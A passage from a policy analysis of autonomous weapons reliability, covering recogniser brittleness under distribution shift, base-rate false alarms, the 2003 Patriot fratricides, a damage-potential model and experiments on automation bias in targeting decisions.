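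Shaya also tried adding images from the new angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types, but this made recognition of the other ten worse. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network named 22.4 per cent of vehicles correctly when it had no images from the new angle. Once it had new images of 30 types, it named only 9 per cent of images of the other ten correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30. If military recognisers behave the same way, collecting new images of enemy tanks but not of farm tractors could lead them to label more tractors as tanks.

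These figures probably overstate the danger to civilians in one respect. The networks had to tell 40 civilian models apart, and confusing two makes of van would not matter in a weapon built to find tanks. Other studies have set tasks closer to finding targets. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) trained 35 versions of image-recognition software on pictures from Italy to find two kinds of landmine on the ground, then tested them on pictures from the United States. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) used simulated drone pictures of a city. The team, which included researchers from West Point and the Defense Department, trained software to find people, vehicles and other objects in clear weather, then tested it on three sets of pictures with mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves.

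| Source | Change | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 96.8% of vehicles named correctly | 22.8% |
| Lekhak and colleagues, best detector in Italy | Italy to the United States | 85% of mines found; 92% of detections correct | 40% found; 46% correct |
| Ngu and colleagues | Clear to mixed weather, simulated | 62% of objects found; 75% of detections correct | 14–35% found; 16–50% correct |

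All 35 mine detectors were less accurate in the United States than in Italy, but the size of the drop varied widely. The detector that did best in Italy fell from 0.908 to 0.470 on an overall score from 0 to 1, while another fell only from 0.880 to 0.799. The second detector had ranked behind 17 others in Italy, so a buyer relying on the Italian results would not have chosen it.

Errors in a test can exaggerate a drop. In the original mine data, the labels for the two kinds of mine were swapped in the American pictures. Correcting this alone raised the average score of one family of detectors from about 10 to 35 out of 100. Lekhak and colleagues used the corrected labels to compare all 35 detectors, so the drops they found do not come from this mistake.

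Ngu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, adding simple rules to discard doubtful detections, such as when the outline of a pedestrian overlaps that of a vehicle. In the hardest weather, the share of correct detections rose from 16 to 54 per cent. The software still missed most of the objects, because discarding detections cannot recover objects the network failed to detect. A weapon using such rules would select fewer wrong targets but miss many real ones. That trade-off may be acceptable when civilians are nearby, although 46 per cent of the remaining detections would still be wrong.

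The experiments by Shaya and by Ngu and colleagues are good evidence that recognisers are brittle, but they did not test people on the same images, so they cannot show how much better a person would have done.

### Why rare targets cause false alarms

How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of targets among all the objects the recogniser examines. If targets are rare, even a recogniser that keeps its accuracy can be wrong about most of the objects it flags. For example, if it detects 95 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else, most of its alarms will be false when fewer than about 1 per cent of the objects are targets.

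If half of 10,000 objects are targets, the recogniser flags 4,750 of the 5,000 targets and 50 of the 5,000 other objects, so about 99 per cent of the flagged objects are targets. If only one in a hundred is a target, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and 99 of the 9,900 other objects. About 49 per cent of the flagged objects are then targets, although the recogniser's detection and false-alarm rates are the same. With a detection rate *d*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a base rate *p*, the share of flagged objects that are targets is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

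Base rates in war can be much lower than one in a hundred. In the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft by mistake, could have expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks. There were 41,000 aircraft sorties in the same period, according to a Defense Science Board task force cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If a recogniser with the invented rates above had examined each missile and each flight once, it would have flagged eight or nine missiles and 410 aircraft, so only 2 per cent of its alarms would have been real. Its false-alarm rate would have had to be about 1 in 4,800 for even half of its alarms to be real.

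The same arithmetic applies to human observers. If a warship's crew in the Gulf in 1988 had mistaken 1 per cent of one control centre's 1,700 weekly airliners for attackers, it would have misjudged 17 a week. Careful observers allow for this by asking for stronger evidence where targets are rare. Engineers can do the same by raising the threshold, since one that suits a tank battle is much too low for a road full of refugees. But they need to know how common targets are, which can change within hours.

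Distribution shift can also raise the false-alarm rate. If the rate in the example rose from 1 to 5 per cent in an unfamiliar town where one object in a hundred was a target, the share of flagged objects that were targets would fall from 49 to 16 per cent.

### Deliberate deception and shared flaws

An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Camouflage keeps a real target's score below the threshold, and a decoy gives a worthless object a high score. Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2016 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists spoofing among the possible causes of failure. It also lists the use of civilians as shields and "behavioural hacking", in which an opponent exploits the way a weapon reacts.

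Camouflage already limits automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, Air Force Times reports. He thought it was effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and he gave no rate for attacks on the wrong object. His company leaves the final strike decision to a human operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the reporter.

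People fall for decoys and camouflage too, but an enemy who captures a weapon can run its recognition software on thousands of disguises and keep the ones that work. With access to the network's internal numbers, the enemy can also calculate which small changes to an image lower the score most, and some of those changes would look meaningless to a person. If a network relies on the background as heavily as Shaya's did, simply parking a tank on a different kind of ground might be enough to fool it.

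A disguise that defeats one copy of a recogniser also defeats every other copy in the same situation, and the same is true of an accidental flaw. Suppose each of 100 identical weapons has a 1 per cent chance of striking a wrong target on a given day. If their errors are independent, one weapon errs per day on average, and the chance that ten or more err on the same day is less than one in a million. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, which some condition triggers on one day in a hundred, the average is still one error per day, but all 100 weapons strike wrong targets on that day and none do on the other 99.

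Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, warned that such a flaw could lead to "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Human units can fail together too, but people differ more than copies of a program do. For example, the crew of the *Vincennes* took Flight 655 for an attacker, while the captain of the *Sides* judged it harmless. When two copies of the same recogniser receive the same image, their agreement confirms nothing, because they will make the same mistake.

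When weapons run identical software, engineers who find a flaw can correct it in all of them, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one and they may forget. This advantage depends on someone noticing the flaw, which in war may not happen until after the first wrong attacks.

### Normal accidents

A recogniser is only one part of a weapon, and a weapon may be linked to sensors, communications and other weapons. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents even if people design and run them carefully. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, there is "no slack or buffer or give" between parts, so trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening.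 Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

UNIDIR applies this theory to autonomous weapons, which it expects to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of larger systems that are. It cites the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, which all happened despite careful planning, training and backup equipment. In an invented example of how this might happen with weapons, an update to a drone's camera makes its images slightly sharper, which raises the target scores that its recognition software gives to farm vehicles. A second drone treats the first one's detections as confirmation of its own, and both attack within seconds. Each part worked as its designers intended, and testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem.

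The main objection to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. If they are right, accidents depend on the organisation as well as the technology, and a disciplined military could run autonomous weapons safely.

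But the comparison with weapons is imperfect. Air traffic controllers practise on live traffic every day and learn from near misses, and nobody is trying to mislead them. An autonomous weapon may not meet a real enemy until the first day of a war. A junior sailor can halt flight operations on a carrier, but an unsupervised weapon has nobody in that role.

Perrow's theory is weaker as an argument about whether humans or autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes. Scharre writes that failures in complex systems may be unlikely, but over a long enough period "they are inevitable". That is true of anything with a fixed chance of failure, including a platoon of soldiers. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure per mission, the chance of at least one serious failure in 10,000 missions is 63 per cent. If the chance per mission is 1 in a million, the chance over the same number of missions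 is 1 per cent. The theory gives a reason to expect unforeseen failures, but no estimate of how often they will happen.

### Whether better systems would solve the problem

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that brittleness shrinks as technology improves, and some evidence supports them. In the *ATRNet-STAR* tests, the best network still identified 89.2 per cent of vehicles correctly in a radar frequency band missing from its training data. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used generative AI to create extra training pictures resembling the places where a vehicle detector would work. This improved results by 4 to 23 per cent compared with training only on pictures from the original place. Ngu and colleagues found that software trained on pictures with one dominant kind of bad weather performed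 better in mixed weather than software trained on clear skies.

More varied training data help, but armies have trouble collecting them. Defense One notes that pedestrians are easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles. Fang and colleagues' method also requires developers to know something about the new place beforehand, and an enemy will look for conditions the developers did not prepare for.

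Scharre replies to the supporters that more capable systems are more complex, which makes their limits harder to predict. He argues that people can manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons by using them only in limited, controlled situations. Sailors know that the Phalanx reacts to an object's speed and course, so they can work out in advance which harmless aircraft might set it off. Nobody can predict a mine detector's false alarms from the 9 million adjustable numbers inside it. A more capable weapon may fail less often, but its failures may surprise its users more.

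Shaya tested a large network, SARATR-X, that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. In ordinary tests it did about as well as a smaller network. But when Shaya blanked out the vehicles, it scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the smaller network, a sign that it had learned more from the background, and it did worse when the terrain changed. Lekhak and colleagues found that larger versions of a mine detector were not consistently better than smaller ones in Italy or the United States.

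But some limits can be checked automatically. A radar's viewing angle is always known, so Shaya suggests that software should pass an image to an analyst whenever the angle is too far from those in the training data. Terrain and enemy tactics are harder to quantify. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three free software tools that warn when drone pictures no longer resemble the training data. The tools differed in what they detected and in how much computing time they needed, which matters on a small drone that may have seconds to act. A weapon that broke off its attack after a reliable warning would be less dangerous than one that carried on.

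### What developers have said about reliability

Reliability was one of Anthropic's arguments in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

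The statement carries some weight, because Anthropic knows its own models well and was risking the loss of a large customer. But Amodei gave no error rates, and he was writing about general-purpose models such as Claude, not radar recognisers or the Phalanx. The military was already using Claude in a semi-autonomous role. Within Maven, it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Air Force Times. This use is consistent with Amodei's position if a person checks the output well enough to catch mistakes.

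Such mistakes may be hard to see. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a US military trial in which AI tools drew up plans faster than people did. The tools' errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and noticing them took expertise.

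## How a person can catch an error and limit the damage

A person can spot a machine's targeting error before the weapon fires, or switch the weapon off after a wrong attack, before it attacks again. Spotting an error in advance usually takes knowledge that the machine lacks, and time to use it. Stopping a weapon that has already gone wrong takes less insight, because the wrong attack serves as a warning, but someone has to hear of it and be able to switch the weapon off. Scharre bases much of his case for keeping people involved on this ability to stop a failing weapon. He argues that operators may be able to keep the damage small even when they cannot prevent the failure.

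### Preventing a wrong attack

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's automated warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. Petrov reported a malfunction instead. He thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he knew the computer system was new. Soviet satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the system misidentified as missile launches.

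The small number of missiles mattered because it was much more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a real attack would begin with five or fewer missiles one time in 1,000, while a false alarm would show five or fewer nine times in ten. Seeing so few would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by 900. The warning system could not make this inference because it had no information about how governments start nuclear wars. Its engineers could have written a rule that treated small attacks as suspect, but only if they had foreseen the need. With such a rule, the system would also have dismissed a small attack that was real, and Petrov could not rule one out either. Asking Washington over the hotline would not have helped, because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

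A 2014 documentary about Petrov is called *The Man Who Saved the World*. The title may be right, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Tension was high that autumn, and some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a surprise attack. His superiors might have ordered a counterattack, or they might have noticed, as Petrov did, that five missiles were too few for a real attack. The system he overruled only gave warnings, so other people would still have had to decide whether to launch.

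A case from the 1999 Kosovo war shows more clearly what would have happened if nobody had intervened. On 17 April two American F-15E crews set out to attack a mobile radar in Serbia, using coordinates from their air operations centre. One crew launched an AGM-130, a weapon that an officer in the aircraft steers using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar. If he had not diverted the weapon, it would have struck at or near the church. The mistake was probably human, since people had supplied the coordinates.

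Some weapons combine a human check with an automatic one. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target. Scharre considers this close to the best arrangement, because the software tracks aircraft more reliably than people do and the person can react to something nobody planned for. But the person adds protection only by using knowledge the software lacks, as Petrov and the F-15E officer did.

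### Damage potential

The harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it depends, according to Scharre, on how destructive each attack is, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long people take to step in. Because identical weapons share software flaws, he adds together the damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation. He gives no formula, but a simple model covers most of these factors:

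wrong attacks = *N* × min(*M*, *r* × *t*)

*N* is the number of weapons that share the flaw, *M* the number of shots each one carries, *r* the number of shots it fires per minute, and *t* the number of minutes until someone stops it. The formula uses the smaller ("min") of the two quantities in the brackets because a weapon cannot fire more shots than it carries.

Take an invented launcher that holds 16 missiles, fires six a minute and, because of a flaw, treats friendly aircraft as enemies.

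| Control over each launcher | Wrong shots, one launcher | Wrong shots, twenty launchers |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot, and refuses after one mistake | 1 | 20 |
| A supervisor stops it after one minute | 6 | 120 |
| A supervisor stops it after three minutes | 16 | 320 |
| Nobody can stop it | 16 | 320 |

A supervisor who needs three minutes to intervene is no better than none, because the launcher is empty after two minutes and 40 seconds. If the launcher fired 60 missiles a minute, it would be empty after 16 seconds, and even the supervisor who needs one minute would be too late. The figures for twenty launchers assume that each crew learns only from its own mistakes. If the first crew warned the others in time, the totals could be much lower.

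Scharre applies the idea to weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. A Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw in their seekers, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target because it searches a larger area for longer. But it can attack only once, so *M* is 1, and 20 faulty Harpies could make at most 20 wrong attacks. Twenty autonomous drones with four missiles each could make 80. Stopping further launches would not prevent wrong attacks by weapons already in the air if their crews could not recall them.

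The model gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that every shot goes to a wrong target and that there are enough wrong targets within reach. It counts a 2,000-pound bomb the same as a bullet. It also leaves out how often the flaw causes an error, so a weapon with low damage potential is not necessarily safe.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented test of whether people can serve as a fail-safe comes from the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and a crew monitors the results from a control station. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the Patriot is a supervised autonomous weapon, meaning that it can fire without approval while the crew watches and can intervene.

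John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misclassification is more likely.

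In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile systems were used to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both airmen, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) attributed the shootdown partly to the very broad criteria for such missiles in the Patriot's software and the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder.

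The Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so it fired only after a person approved the shot. The newly trained crew had less than a minute to decide and was watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the plane as friendly, according to extracts in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

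The operator was hardly an independent safeguard, having little to go on except the classification software's label and the missing transponder reply. Scharre nevertheless describes the software, the friend-or-foe system and the operator as three independent safeguards that all failed at once. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, all three fail together once in a million. If the operator approves whatever the other two indicate, a wrong shot gets through once in 10,000.

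A day later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot also mistook a friendly force for an enemy and fired on the battery, destroying the radar but killing nobody.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before any shot. The system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars probably produced a false ballistic missile track. Two batteries reported it to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Their agreement was weak evidence, since similar radars can make the same mistake. When the officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic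 mode.

The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the jet, but this is not certain. Scharre wrote in 2016 that Army investigators still did not know why the missile hit the F/A-18, and Hawley (2007) had earlier written, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile.

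The standby order was meant to limit the damage, and it partly worked, since the Tornado mistake was not repeated. But it addressed only the failure that had already happened, not false missile tracks, which had yet to cause an accident. It also created a new risk, because with the system still in automatic mode, an instruction to get ready had the same effect as an instruction to fire. Operators had one more chance to intervene, because they can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

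After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign.

Scharre concludes that people kept two accidents from becoming mass fratricide, and that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. The F-16 incident supports this conclusion, as do exercises in which Patriots repeatedly "fired" on friendly planes. But how many more aircraft it might have shot down is guesswork. Another accident like the Tornado's would have required another aircraft with a dead transponder and a flight path that met the criteria, and Scharre thinks the F/A-18 accident was too unusual to have happened again.

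### What the investigations found

American Patriots fired on 11 targets during the campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the decisions to fire were wrong, a fratricide rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 52 per cent, because there were only 11 cases. The campaign involved 41,000 sorties, so the risk to a pilot on one flight was much smaller, at one shootdown for every 20,500 flights.

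The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Patriots performed much worse in self-defence. By Hawley's count of the 11 engagements, American Patriots never fired at a real anti-radiation missile, so the Tornado was the only thing they shot down in self-defence.

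The board found that the friend-or-foe system had "performed very poorly". Exercises had exposed the problem long before, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the radars of different services did not share their data well, which could leave a Patriot battery largely isolated. It criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

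Army general Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team blamed designers, trainers and commanders more than the crews. Prewar tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses never covered this. They drilled crews in routines and left out difficult judgments. The Army's own inquiry described a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

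Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. Many of the documents he relies on are classified, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic operation and the trust in software.

His findings also weaken the argument that people are less likely than copies of a program to all fail in the same way, because training can give people a shared flaw too. The Army had up to 40 Patriot batteries in the war and had taught all their crews to trust the same software.

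The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which makes the Patriot wait for an operator's explicit consent (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot can both identify radar tracks automatically, propose targets, or fire without approval while a person keeps the power to stop them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these options. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Several trained sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic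 mode.

A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said crews must assume the contact was an enemy, even though the equipment might have been at fault.

Neither service's approach prevented disaster. Patriot operators accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data from Aegis, and having several sailors involved did not prevent the mistake. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that an organisation's rules and training influence how far its people rely on a machine, but cannot remove the risk. These few accidents cannot show which approach is safer, because ships and land batteries face different traffic and nobody has published how many aircraft each system examined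 and correctly left alone.

### Failures that nobody notices

In the damage model, *t* starts when the weapon fails, so it includes the time before anyone notices. A supervisor who can press a button in one second may need an hour to learn that there is a reason to. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators surrounded by alarms took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They took some wrong steps in the meantime.

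A Patriot crew sees symbols on a screen, and when a missile hits, the target's symbol disappears whether it was an enemy missile or a friendly jet. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down the F/A-18 knew for certain what they had hit. Armed forces notice within hours that one of their own aircraft is missing, but they may take much longer to learn that they have killed civilians. American generals at first defended the Kabul drone strike. If a program had picked the car as the target, they would probably have counted the strike as a success and left the program running.

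When *t* is long, the model's result depends only on the number of weapons and the ammunition they carry. Limits on either can reduce the damage even if nobody notices the error. Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers" that halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. A launcher could likewise stop after two shots until a person gave fresh permission. Twenty of the launchers in the example could then fire at most 40 wrong shots before someone had to decide whether to continue, instead of 320. The person might still give permission without realising that the first two shots were mistakes, but would have a reason to check.

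### The cost of delay

The damage model counts only attacks that should not have happened, so it leaves out the harm that follows when a weapon fires too late or fails to fire when it should. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report in *The Human Side of Automation* that Patriots engaged ballistic missiles automatically in both wars against Iraq, with operators monitoring. They argue that missiles now approach too fast, and air defence has become too complex, for crews to manage without automation. Hawley criticises the Patriot but accepts near-autonomous operation against an attack by many missiles at once, which could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He also warns against supervisors who trust the system too little and interfere too much.

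Requiring a person to approve each shot reduces total harm when the wrong attacks it prevents would have been worse than the threats it lets through. Suppose that 12 missiles arrive within one minute and a crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The crew can fire at only six, and the other six get through. In automatic mode the battery could fire at all 12. Even if it also shot down a friendly aircraft with two people on board, it might well save lives overall, because one warhead hitting a crowded barracks could kill more than two people. If the same battery then spends a month among friendly aircraft and no missile comes, requiring approval lets no missiles through, and automatic mode only adds the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

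The war produced a count of aircraft lost to automation and human error, but nobody seems to have measured the losses that slower decisions would have caused. When the Air Force took away the Patriots' authority to fire, Hawley writes, it in effect took them out of the fight, because asking for permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. By luck, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

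A compromise that lets the weapon fire automatically at ballistic missiles but requires approval for everything else still relies on the software to tell missiles from aircraft. The software failed to do this when the Patriot misidentified the Tornado as a missile. The batteries involved on 2 April were in an automatic mode meant for ballistic missiles, and a false track was enough to make one fire.

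The argument from speed is also much weaker for weapons that attack targets on the ground. Defenders have a minute or less to respond to an incoming missile, but a parked truck or a radar station will often still be there in ten minutes.

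## When human approval becomes a formality

An officer with ten minutes to check a target may still approve it in ten seconds. People often accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, a habit psychologists call automation bias. They may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). If an operator approves every target the software proposes, the weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous, but in practice the software chooses the targets.

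### Why people stop checking

Checking a reliable machine is dull and seldom finds an error. If a targeting program errs once in 100 recommendations and a reviewer checks 20 a day, the reviewer will get a wrong one about every five days. The rest of the time, a careful check has the same result as a careless one.

Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people with automation bias become less vigilant about both the machine and the task. One of their examples is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car but requires the driver to watch the road. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested it and admitted in an email that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, which he knew was not a recommended use. Within weeks, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and ignored several alerts.

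A more accurate machine can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Deferring to the software can even be sensible. Suppose the software labels 90 per cent of targets correctly and a reviewer working independently labels 80 per cent correctly. They will disagree on about 26 targets in every 100, and the software will be correct on 18 of these and the reviewer on eight. A reviewer with no other information will be right most often by always deferring, but then the review changes nothing. To do better, the reviewer needs a way to recognise the eight disagreements in which the software is wrong.

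That usually requires information from outside the machine. In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Post Office managers trusted the system's figures despite substantial contrary evidence, and accepted the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of the people running branches were thieves.

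The more targets an officer has to review, the less time they can spend on each. In an eight-hour shift, an officer can review eight targets at an hour each, or 1,440 at 20 seconds each. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, a US Army corps that used the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. They add that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A force could use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to carry out more attacks.

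### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that people would take the task seriously. The robot's script included a warning that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were actually random.

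The first experiment involved 135 students, and the second involved 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the adults 67.3 per cent. In those rounds, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent among the students, and from 65 to 41.3 per cent among the adults. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, so the loss over the whole task was roughly half as large. Making the robot look human had little effect. The adults reversed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time with a humanoid, and 65.1 per cent with a plain device that displayed its answer as text.

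These results show only that people may follow a useless adviser when they are unsure and can check neither its record nor its answer. Participants who changed their minds had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100. Nobody told participants whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. They were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so they resisted the robot more when giving way would have meant killing someone.

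Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI program or human analyst, and changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice contradicts a person half the time, so when the adviser disagreed, participants may have changed their answer nearly twice as often.

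How readily people followed the AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The figure for the most knowledgeable is uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right.

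Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. These rounds gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor visibility.

### Evidence from military participants

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.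 Kahn and colleagues describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

West Point's training may explain some of this, but the civilians were also much worse at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, which is close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for this difference in skill is rough because each person had only five practice rounds. The civilians also took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

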